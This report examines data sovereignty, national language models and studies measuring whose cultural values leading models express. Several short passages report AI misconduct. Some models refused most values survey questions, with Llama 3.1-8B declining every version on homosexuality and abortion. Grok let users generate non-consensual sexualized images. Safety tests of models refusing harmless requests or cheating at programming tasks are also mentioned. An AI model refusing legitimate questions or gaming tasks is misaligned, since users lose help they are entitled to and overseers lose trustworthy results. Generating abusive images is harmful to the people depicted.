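# Data sovereignty, national language models and whose values AI reflects

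## What are data sovereignty and national language models meant to fix?

Data sovereignty is the claimed right of a state, a people or a community to decide how others collect, share and use data from or about it. A national language model, also called a sovereign model, is one that a country builds at home, with state money or backing, and presents as an alternative to foreign models. Supporters often defend both as remedies for the same complaint, that people in most countries take advice from AI systems made elsewhere, whose answers on family, religion or politics may differ from their own.

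Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what should come next. Few countries make the leading ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, attributes 50 notable AI models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Microsoft's count, with only seven countries hosting a model near the frontier and China's best 5.3 months behind the best American one.

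Use is far more spread out. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. The United States, which makes the most models, ranked 21st at 31.3%.

Someone in Amman or Manila may ask a Californian company's model whether to marry outside the faith, or how much of their salary to send home to their parents. The reply can be in good Arabic or Tagalog and still rest on judgements that few people nearby share. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural leanings of language models, describes this failure as fluency in the user's language combined with a cultural logic from elsewhere. Diplomats have raised this concern too. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in Bangkok that, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing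 Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, treats ownership of model creation as a precondition for models that reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values". That July, the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) called for developing countries to help set AI standards, so that governance reflects their values too.

Value misrepresentation is a mismatch between the value judgements in a model's output and those of its users or the people it is supposed to describe. It differs from a lack of cultural knowledge (facts about a society). A model may correctly name the four great holidays of the Joseon dynasty and still advise a Korean woman about her mother-in-law the way an American advice column would.

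### How developers make a language model

Whether control over data or models can fix such a mismatch depends on where a model's judgements come from. Explaining that requires a short account of how models are trained.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Mathematically, it minimizes the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The model learns cultural patterns from the text at this stage, though nobody writes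 any values into it. For example, if Korean sentences about New Year's morning tend to continue with children bowing to their grandparents, and English ones with a hangover, the model learns both continuations but gets more training on whichever appears more often in its data.

Critics therefore look first at the mix of training text. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that English made up roughly 92–95% of the training data of two American models, GPT-3 and Llama 3. AI Singapore, that country's national AI programme, pretrained the first version of its SEA-LION model on a trillion tokens. Southeast Asian languages made up 13% of that data, compared with less than 0.5% of the data for Meta's Llama 2, according to a study that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finished in December 2024. Even so,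 64% of SEA-LION's data was English.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers then use supervised fine-tuning, training it on example requests paired with good answers. PhoGPT's developers pretrained the Vietnamese model on 102 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on instructions with responses and nearly 300,000 conversations. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, but whoever writes or chooses that text decides what a good answer is.

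The next stage is preference optimization. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and people, or another model working from written guidelines, mark the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. The raters decide, case by case, whether frankness is better than tact or whether a daughter's own wishes outweigh her duty to her parents. Outsiders can seldom check how the raters made these decisions. The Carnegie Endowment notes that researchers who graded the openness of large companies' models found little information about this stage.

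Finally, a model can be given instructions at the time of use. A chatbot's operator can begin every conversation with a text that tells the model how to behave, and users can add their own requests. The operator can also have the system look up documents, such as a country's statutes, and give them to the model. These methods don't change the model's parameters, and they are cheap and available to customers who could never train a model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision guide for governments, describes a bought model with controlled document lookup as the safer choice in some cases.

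Few governments need to go through all the stages themselves. A developer can take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further if it has open weights, meaning that its maker has released the numerical parameters for others to download, run and retrain. Some licences forbid commercial use. The makers of many of the strongest models have not released their weights. Stanford HAI records access through a programming interface for 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025, which means that customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's machines.

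Meta publishes Llama's weights, but the pretraining data is not readily accessible. A ministry that adapts Llama therefore inherits whatever the model learned in pretraining without being able to inspect the data. Most Southeast Asian developers have taken this route anyway because of the cost. The Carnegie Endowment calls this a paradox, because they were fine-tuning models whose biases they wanted to escape.

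### Who claims sovereignty over data

States make the loudest claims to data sovereignty, but *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a literature review, also traces the idea to Indigenous communities, social movements and ordinary users of technology. It summarizes an earlier review of 341 publications, which found that meaningful control was central to the idea but found no agreement on who should have it, over what, or in the service of which values. Control can mean ownership, rules of access, a right to withdraw data, or a say in how others interpret it.

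For a state, data sovereignty is mainly a matter of jurisdiction. States usually pursue it through data localization, a legal duty to keep certain data inside the country. (Localizing a model, by contrast, means adapting one global model to a country's language, law and customs.) In the AI Index's policy chapter, Stanford HAI counts 77 data localization measures in East Asia and the Pacific through 2024, 71 in sub-Saharan Africa, 66 in Europe and Central Asia, and three in North America. A server inside the country can still run a foreign company's software. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper on autonomy and interdependence, cautions that localization is not enough for sovereignty, which would also have to cover the technology that stores and processes the data.

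Indigenous data sovereignty is the same claim made by Indigenous peoples as peoples, including against the state they live in. *IKTRACE* (2026), a study of how academic papers represent Indigenous knowledge, defines it as an inherent right to govern the collection, access and use of data about a community's lands, cultures and knowledge systems. This right covers much more than ordinary privacy law, which protects individuals. A creation story or the use of a medicinal plant is not one person's private information. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which works on a family of North American Indigenous languages, forbids unauthorized data mining and in one case demanded that AI repositories delete material they should not have had.

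Other communities may also want a say in what happens to their words, but they usually have no territory or treaty to base that claim on. Examples include speakers of a minority language, members of a faith, and the volunteers who assembled the first dataset for the Malay model MaLLaM.

These claims can conflict. Indonesians speak more than 700 languages. If the government gathers recordings of a language with few speakers for a national model, it strengthens its position relative to American companies but may override the speakers, who never agreed. Tran adds that national repositories can leave out minority knowledge. Refusing to share data also has a drawback, because if a people keeps its texts out of every training set, models will describe it from what outsiders have written.

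### Why governments want their own models

Chae and colleagues, at Seoul National University, searched the academic literature and concluded that "sovereign LLM" had no accepted definition. They then drew three criteria from how people use the term in policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government-backed projects. First, domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI agenda or with public funding. Second, the training data is local, or the developers select it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. Third, the model is presented, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mostly English-centric models.

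These criteria are broad. Models that meet them include HyperClovaX, which the South Korean company Naver trained largely on Korean text, and Thailand's Typhoon, a fine-tuned Llama 3. Chae and colleagues also include France's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, which have users all over the world. The criteria cover where a model comes from, what goes into it and how it is presented, so a model can meet all of them regardless of the values it expresses, and even if nobody in its home country uses it.

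A country may also want its own language model for reasons other than values. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) lists six motives, one of which is cultural and linguistic representation. The others are national security (foreign systems may contain backdoors or serve influence operations), privacy and control of data, a domestic industry, freedom to regulate, and strategic autonomy, meaning that essential services keep running through a trade war or a worse crisis.

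Recent events have given the last two more weight. In December 2025 Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, began letting users generate sexualized images of women and children without consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok within weeks and lifted the bans only after xAI restricted the feature. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers at once to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July. The suspension gave other governments a sound reason to want their own models, even if they had no objection to the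 values that American models express.

A programme can serve one of these motives without serving the others, which matters when judging it. A ministry that runs an unmodified American open-weights model in its own data centre improves privacy and continuity but does not change the model's judgements. Research that Tran reviews found that official discussion of AI sovereignty in the European Union has generally given more weight to jurisdiction and competitiveness than to the sovereignty of citizens.

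Sellers have reasons to present these separate motives as one. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, tells governments that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence". Dale observes that Huang has been pitching the idea since at least 2023, with nation states as the next wealthy customers after the big cloud companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the promise to preserve cultures can hide the extraction of cheap labour from data annotators.

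### Four conditions for a remedy

A claim to data or a national model may be worthwhile for any of these other reasons, but it has to meet four conditions to correct value misrepresentation.

**Control** means that the claimant can in fact decide what happens to the data or the model, which takes more than formal rights. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reported Stanford researchers' view that "sovereign" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give a country more say over location and jurisdiction but not control over the underlying technology. Control also comes in degrees. A state may be legally free to leave its cloud provider but reluctant to do so because it would have to rewrite its applications, move its data and rebuild its fine-tuned models.

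**Effect.** The decision changes the values the model expresses. China shows why this is a separate condition. Its government requires domestic models to embed socialist values and has more power over its developers than most governments do. Yet *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found American values persisting in the Chinese models it tested. It compared the answers of Chinese and American models with those of people in both countries on two questionnaires about morals and values.

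**Authority.** Whoever decides should speak for the people concerned. An American company that decides what counts as harm for hundreds of millions of foreigners plainly has trouble meeting this standard, but a national government can too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* notes that many countries need a model to respect different laws or values in different provinces. A national government that picks one setting for all provinces still misrepresents some of their people.

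A sovereign model helps only if the people it is meant for use it. In December 2024, Llama 3 had about 27,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like, while SEA-LION had 282. Stars measure developers' interest, so they are a poor guide to public use, but Fulcrum also names adoption as the key risk for sovereign models, given the head start of ChatGPT and its rivals. Frontier companies, which make the most capable general models, already have users when they localize their products, but the people whose values are at stake have little control over what those companies do.

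## Whose values do the leading models express today?

Anyone who claims that a national model corrects the misrepresentation of a country's values needs a way to measure that misrepresentation. Most researchers borrow their method from opinion polling. They ask a model survey questions, record the share of its answers that goes to each option, and compare those shares with the ones from a country's respondents.

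Suppose a survey asks whether grown children must support their ageing parents, with the options "always", "it depends" and "no". The model's answers split 20/50/30 in per cent. People in country A answer 60/30/10, and people in country B answer 25/45/30. A common measure adds up the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

*d* = ½ Σ |*mᵢ* − *cᵢ*|

Here *mᵢ* is the model's share for option *i* and *cᵢ* is the country's. The distance is ½(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.40 for country A and ½(0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05 for country B. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It runs from 0, when the two splits are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. It equals the smallest share of the country's people who would have to change their answers for the country's split to match the model's, which is four in ten in country A and one in twenty in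 country B. Researchers average the distance over many questions, and the model's answers most resemble the opinions of the country with the lowest average.

Total variation treats every change of answer alike, even though "always" is further from "no" than from "it depends". When the options have a natural order, some researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps people would have to move. In country A, 20% of people would move one step and 20% would move two, an average of 0.6 steps across the whole population. Dividing by the maximum of two steps gives a distance of 0.30, compared with 0.025 for country B. Distances from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same formula.

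The human answers often come from the World Values Survey, which has repeatedly asked national samples, mostly of a thousand people or more, much the same questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used a handful of these questions to map the world's cultures on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, obedience and family norms. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, political participation and quality of life. Researchers can place a model on this map as if it were a country.

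### Which way models lean by default

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA from 353 World Values Survey questions and 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's international polls. They put the questions to a model from their own company, Anthropic, and recorded the probability it gave each answer option. When the question mentioned no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

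The model's answers could differ widely even from those of the public they were closest to. When choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model was more one-sided than any of the publics it was supposed to resemble. It gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map with 107 countries and found them near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models of American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese origin. Two could not be placed because they refused too many questions. The other ten, including the Chinese models, all fell in the self-expressive half of the map. This is consistent with *Made-in China, Thinking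 in America*, which found American values in Chinese models.

The models vary a great deal in how far they lean toward self-expression. The average country scores about 0.4 on Nguyen and Ahmad's self-expression axis. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 3.66, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model they tested, scored 1.28. One model is weak evidence that the lean is shrinking, and most of the others they tested were small or old.

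Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to estimate how "a population of adults" would answer, rather than to give its own opinions, and compared the estimate with 40 countries. On average, the estimate was 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. Always guessing the centre of the map would have been off by only 0.40 units. When no country is named, these models' estimates therefore represent people in general poorly.

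### Asking in another language, or naming a country

The language a person writes in gives a chatbot a hint about where they live, but in 2023 this had little effect on the opinions chatbots expressed. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers to the Russian version still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion.

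Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ran a similar test on four more recent models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. When asked the plain question in English, the models gave answers that were on average 0.31 to 0.37 away from the human answers. The researchers then tried four changes: translating the question, adding that the user came from the country, telling the model to answer as if it came from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table gives the average reduction in distance, and a negative number means that the model's answers moved further from the human answers.

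| Model | Translated question | "I am from …" | "Answer as if you are from …" | "How would someone from … answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation made three of the four models slightly worse. Saying "I am from Jordan" helped three of them a little. Asking for a prediction produced the largest gain for every model except Claude, which improved just as little as when it was told to answer as if it came from the country. Gemini's prediction figure may be less reliable because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of those questions.

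The remaining distance looks worse than it is because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with a divided public, which meant the distance could not fall to zero. If a country splits 60/30/10 on a question with unordered options, a model that picks the most popular answer is still 0.40 away. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than the size of the remaining distance.

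The improvement also depended on the country and the subject. It was large for Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and small for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the plain English answers needed less correction. Religion was the easiest subject for all four models. Trust in institutions was among the hardest. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in India than the survey found, and failed to predict the unusually high level in China. The models' answers seem to reflect a rough picture of each country that is accurate about the things outsiders notice.

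In 2023, a model asked how people in a given country would answer a question could produce a caricature of their views. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. It assigned a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians chose, and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% chose.

Newer models place whole countries much more accurately. When Daryani and colleagues named the country, the average error fell from 0.49–0.62 to 0.15–0.24. Claude, GPT and Qwen all still placed countries too far towards self-expression, and Qwen, the Chinese model, erred the most. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries with the largest errors. Most of these have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the errors.

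The estimates were also out of date. On average they matched a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the country's latest one, and adding the year to the question made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the change. A government worried about how its society appears to the world has reason to care, since a country that has liberalized or turned back to tradition may keep its old reputation.

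All this concerns cultural knowledge, but a model that correctly estimates what Jordanians think about divorce may not use the estimate when a Jordanian asks for advice. Wedgwood and colleagues found a gap between the results for the prompts "I am from …" and "How would someone from … answer?", which suggests that GPT-5.4 in particular can estimate a public's views better than its ordinary answers show. Whether it should use those estimates is a separate question. A secular woman in Amman may have turned to the chatbot because she didn't want the majority's opinion, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on when a model should adapt.

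A country's average opinion is also easier to predict than the opinions of its individual citizens. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between social groups in opinion surveys. The two models scored 79% to 83% on predicting the direction of these differences, with half credit whenever they gave a group the national figure. Those scores are impressive, but other models have done poorly at a different task, simulating citizens one at a time.

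More capable models have not automatically become better at imitating a public's views. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol 640 invented personas and compared their choices on eight issues with Korean survey results. The shares differed by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 30 points for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The result was similar with American personas. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using data from the European Social Survey.

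### How steady are the scores?

A person who says on Monday that abortion is never justifiable will probably say so again on Tuesday, in reply to a slightly different question. Nguyen and Ahmad checked whether models are this consistent. They put each question to their twelve models in 30 versions, which differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times to capture random variation. For each model and question, they added the two kinds of variation together and divided the sum by the spread between models:

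noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation over the repetitions, σ_prompt over the 30 versions, and σ_culture between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models typically differ from each other. This happened in 49 of the 117 scorable pairs of model and question, or 42%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings than it gave under the original version. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units across the map, about as far as the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved.

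This result weakens the finding of a Western lean less than the 42% might suggest. The "signal" in the ratio is the spread between models, so if all models lean the same way, the spread is small and the ratio is high. A high ratio means we often can't rank one model against another on a single question, but it isn't evidence that the models are really on the other side of the map. Both the friendly and the combative tone pushed the average model further towards secular and self-expressive values. The precise coordinates are less reliable, and so is any claim that a given model "is" Dutch or Canadian. Because all the questions were in English, we don't know how the Chinese and Arabic models would have scored in their main languages.

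Refusals also distort the measurements. Llama 3.1-8B declined to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 versions. A model with strict safety training can therefore be missing from the comparison on some of the questions that divide cultures most sharply.

Another approach is to present dilemmas instead of survey questions. *GYROval* contains 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, one leaning towards obedience or the sacred and the other towards emancipation or the secular. The scenarios cover seven topics, such as family and work, and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf or judging what somebody else did. Twenty models took the test in English, and eleven of them also took it in Russian and at a second sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

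Models seem to make more liberal choices when they judge someone else's behaviour than when they act as agents. Across all twenty models, the share of emancipative and secular choices averaged 80% when judging and 57% when acting. GPT-5's emancipative share varied by 31 points between roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 11.

The ranking of the models was more stable. *GYROval* measures this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and averages 1 divided by the number of rankings when they are random. W was at least 0.98 on both value axes across the two temperatures. Across the two languages, it was 0.95 on the emancipative axis and 0.90 on the secular one. Across the four roles, it fell to 0.74 and 0.51, where chance would give 0.25. The ranking was most stable at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, while the Russian model T-Lite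 went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis when the role changed.

So the ranking stays roughly the same when the topic, role, language or temperature changes. *GYROval* used a single prompt template, so it is unknown whether different wording would change the ranking, though Nguyen and Ahmad's results suggest it might. The order of the options was also fixed. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify it, so a model that tended to pick the second option would look progressive. The test can show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more emancipative than GPT-5, but because no people have taken it, it can't show which model is closer to the public in Russia or anywhere else.

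A questionnaire may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. *GYROval* cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Good questionnaires include statements that contradict each other. People who agreed with one side tended to reject the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that agreed with one side also tended to agree with the other, with correlations between +0.61 and +0.81, so much of what looked like a personality was a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

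### From questionnaires to real situations

Even if a model answers a values questionnaire consistently, the questionnaire might be the wrong way to measure its values. People usually ask chatbots about concrete decisions, such as whether to skip a cousin's wedding for a job interview, and few ask them to rate the importance of God from one to ten. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people's answers to abstract questions predict their answers to concrete ones.

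The Re³Culture dataset covers more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each. The researchers screened volunteers for lasting ties to the culture, such as residence, main language and family background, and recruited across ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. Each participant filled in a standard questionnaire that measures ten basic values, including conformity and self-direction. Participants then picked situations that they considered realistic, important in their culture and distinctive of it. For each situation, they ranked the values that should guide the decision and wrote the response they thought right. They did this once for their own view and once for what their community expects.

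Yao and colleagues then took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in a situation, and checked whether the questionnaire put them in the same order. It did so about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This seems to be because priorities change with the subject. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but in personal life choices self-direction got about three times the weight of conformity.

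The figure probably understates how well questionnaires can predict. A language model matched the values participants selected for each situation to the questionnaire's ten, which can add errors, and the researchers chose situations in which reasonable people weigh values differently. A participant's own questionnaire also predicted better than that of a very different participant, so the profiles contain some information. But if a Korean's questionnaire predicts so poorly what that same person would advise, a model that matches Korean questionnaires may still give advice that few Koreans would give.

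Asking people which of two responses they prefer has a different weakness, which is that their choices may reveal little about their values. Yao and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, an earlier dataset in which users compared models' responses and explained their choices. They kept only conversations about values or controversial topics and used a language model to sort the explanations. Only 11.4% of the feedback cited agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% cited helpfulness and 29.5% cited factual accuracy. The share citing values was 10.4% even among the pairs of responses that differed most in their values. Users don't always know or say why they like an answer, so values may have influenced more choices than these figures show. Still, a developer who collects such preferences in Seoul mostly learns which answers people there find useful.

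Re³Culture also found that demographic groups within a culture differ almost as much as cultures do. On its ten-value questionnaire, the average difference was 0.306 between groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. The two numbers would probably be further apart in a worldwide sample, since China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are closer to one another than, say, Jordan and Sweden. Even so, a model that matched the Korean average perfectly could be nearly as far from elderly Koreans as from the Japanese. When Yao and colleagues had models simulate the participants, the simulated answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. In almost every culture, they were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves believed. In Singapore, they fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better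 than smaller groups such as Eurasians. This matters for the condition of authority, because a government that sets one national target has to decide whose answers to include.

### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that leading models by default lean towards self-expression and the opinions of Western publics. Surveys found this in 2023 and again in 2026, in models from several countries and under every tone that Nguyen and Ahmad tried. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) supports the claim with a different kind of evidence. It compared models' responses with what people in five countries wanted from them, rather than relying on surveys that pollsters wrote for other purposes. Within each country, people disagreed about which responses they preferred along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, but the responses of all 21 models matched only the same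 41% of preferences. Many Americans are therefore poorly served too, and switching suppliers would not have helped anyone whose preferences fell outside that 41%.

It is also fairly safe to say that prompting a model in another language does little to correct the lean, and that naming a country helps some models much more than others. The newest systems are a partial exception, because the tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-sol asked them to predict a public's answers or answer as its members, and did not measure their own default answers.

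How large the mismatch appears, which country a model most resembles, and which of two models with middling scores looks more traditional all depend heavily on the method of measurement. A different tone, role or distance formula can change the answer. No one has shown from survey scores alone that a model gives bad advice on a particular Korean or Jordanian dilemma. Showing this requires people from that society to judge the advice itself and say which values they are judging it by.

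This makes the condition of effect fairly hard to meet. A ministry that announces a small gain on World Values Survey questions should show that the gain holds when the questions are reworded and the answer options reordered. It should also compare its model with a much cheaper alternative, a foreign frontier model with one sentence added to the prompt to name the country.

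## Which stage of training sets a model's values?

The case for national models usually assumes that training on local data will produce local values. If so, the obvious first step is to add a country's newspapers, novels and court records to the pretraining text. But a model's advice also depends on the example answers it is trained on later and on which answers raters prefer. If those later stages matter most, adding national text could teach a model the country's language and history very well without changing its advice on, for example, how to handle a disagreement with a mother-in-law.

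### How fine-tuning changes a model's stances

Most researchers test finished models, which makes it hard to say where the models' values came from. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead followed models through the later stages of training. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saving copies along the way. They then asked each copy 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The questions came from the PRISM dataset, whose contributors came from 75 countries, and were split evenly among 11 categories, including immigration and abortion.

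Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then read each answer and gave a probability that it supported the topic, stayed neutral or opposed it. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities over all its answers on that topic:

*v*(topic) = average of (*p*_support, *p*_neutral, *p*_oppose)

If a model's support score on immigration rises from 0.30 before fine-tuning to 0.45 afterwards, its support has drifted by 0.15. The measure does not account for reasons, so an answer that favours immigration because farms need workers counts the same as one that appeals to compassion. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

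The team fine-tuned each model on one of two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca is a smaller set of invented tasks answered by an older OpenAI model. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach ethics.

Both changed the models' stances anyway. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability reached about its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but increased the model's support for immigration by 0.15. The stances in the data explain the difference fairly well. Among the examples close to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

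Two models with identical pretraining ended up with different stances because their developers then trained them on different sets of example answers. This challenges the assumption that local text matters most. It is also good news for a country with little money, since the WildChat set has only about 256,000 training examples.

Some of the early drift may have little to do with values, however. A model fresh from pretraining often rambles or ignores the question, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) describes this effect in Llama 3.1-8B after training on answers from the World Values Survey. The pretrained version did better on later tests of cultural values, but largely because it gave fewer invalid responses. The version that could already follow instructions got worse. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own survey results could easily mistake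 a drop in invalid responses for a cultural improvement.

Bhatia and colleagues worked with small models, but Google DeepMind has found something similar in large ones. Its researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished models. The results were very similar on a range of safety tests, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests or cheats at a programming task. The researchers don't extend the claim to other companies' models. They also didn't test views on religion or family, so the result supports *Value Drifts* only indirectly.

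### Why ranking answers often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned their models, then trained them on two widely used collections of preferred and rejected answers. They tried three methods of preference optimization (PPO, DPO and SimPO) and concluded that the models' values barely changed during this stage.

That conclusion fits some topics better than others. On abortion, training on the first collection, UltraFeedback, changed no probability by more than 0.13. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27, more than the 0.15 change from Alpaca that the researchers treat as a real drift. Still, most of the changes were smaller than those from fine-tuning on WildChat.

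The data seems to be the reason. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. This agrees with the reanalysis of PRISM, in which few users gave their values as the reason for liking an answer. A model can't learn much about what stance to take on immigration from raters' choices between two polite, neutral paragraphs on the subject.

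To check this explanation, the researchers had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supportive and one opposed. They then trained models to prefer the supportive answers and, separately, to prefer the opposed ones. DPO now raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the model was trained to prefer support. When trained to prefer opposition, the DPO model moved only partway toward that stance and did not adopt it as its main position. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO had almost no effect in either direction.

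PPO has so little effect because it penalizes a model for departing from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that training of this kind approximates:

*p*_new(answer) ∝ *p*_old(answer) × exp(β × reward)

The reward is a score for how much raters would like the answer, and β sets how much that score counts relative to the penalty. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model advises a daughter to follow her own wishes 95% of the time and to defer to her parents 5% of the time. If β × reward is 0.5 higher for deferring, the odds of that advice rise by a factor of exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, and the model gives it about 8% of the time. An even split would require a difference of ln 19, or about 2.9. If raters only mildly prefer deference, the model would therefore still recommend independence about 92% of the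 time.

A developer who wants local raters to change a model's values therefore has to show them answers that differ in the values they express, and train the model strongly enough on their choices.

### What pretraining contributes

*Value Drifts* leaves open what the models had learned before fine-tuning. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) address this question in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by studying OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with public training data. They sampled hundreds of thousands of documents and used language models to find the political ones and identify their stance on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total. They then compared this score with the models' responses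 to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3's stances had a correlation of 0.91 with its late pretraining data, where 1 would be a perfect match. After fine-tuning, their correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96. The agreement thus seems to be largely in place by the end of pretraining. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared eight models with five pretraining corpora on issues from US Supreme Court cases and, according to Ceron and colleagues, also found a strong correlation.

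These correlations are less informative than they look. Ceron and colleagues compared only eight issues, and the pretraining corpora correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so OLMo's stances would probably have matched Falcon's training data nearly as well as its own. All the text was in English, so the study had no corpus with very different politics for comparison.

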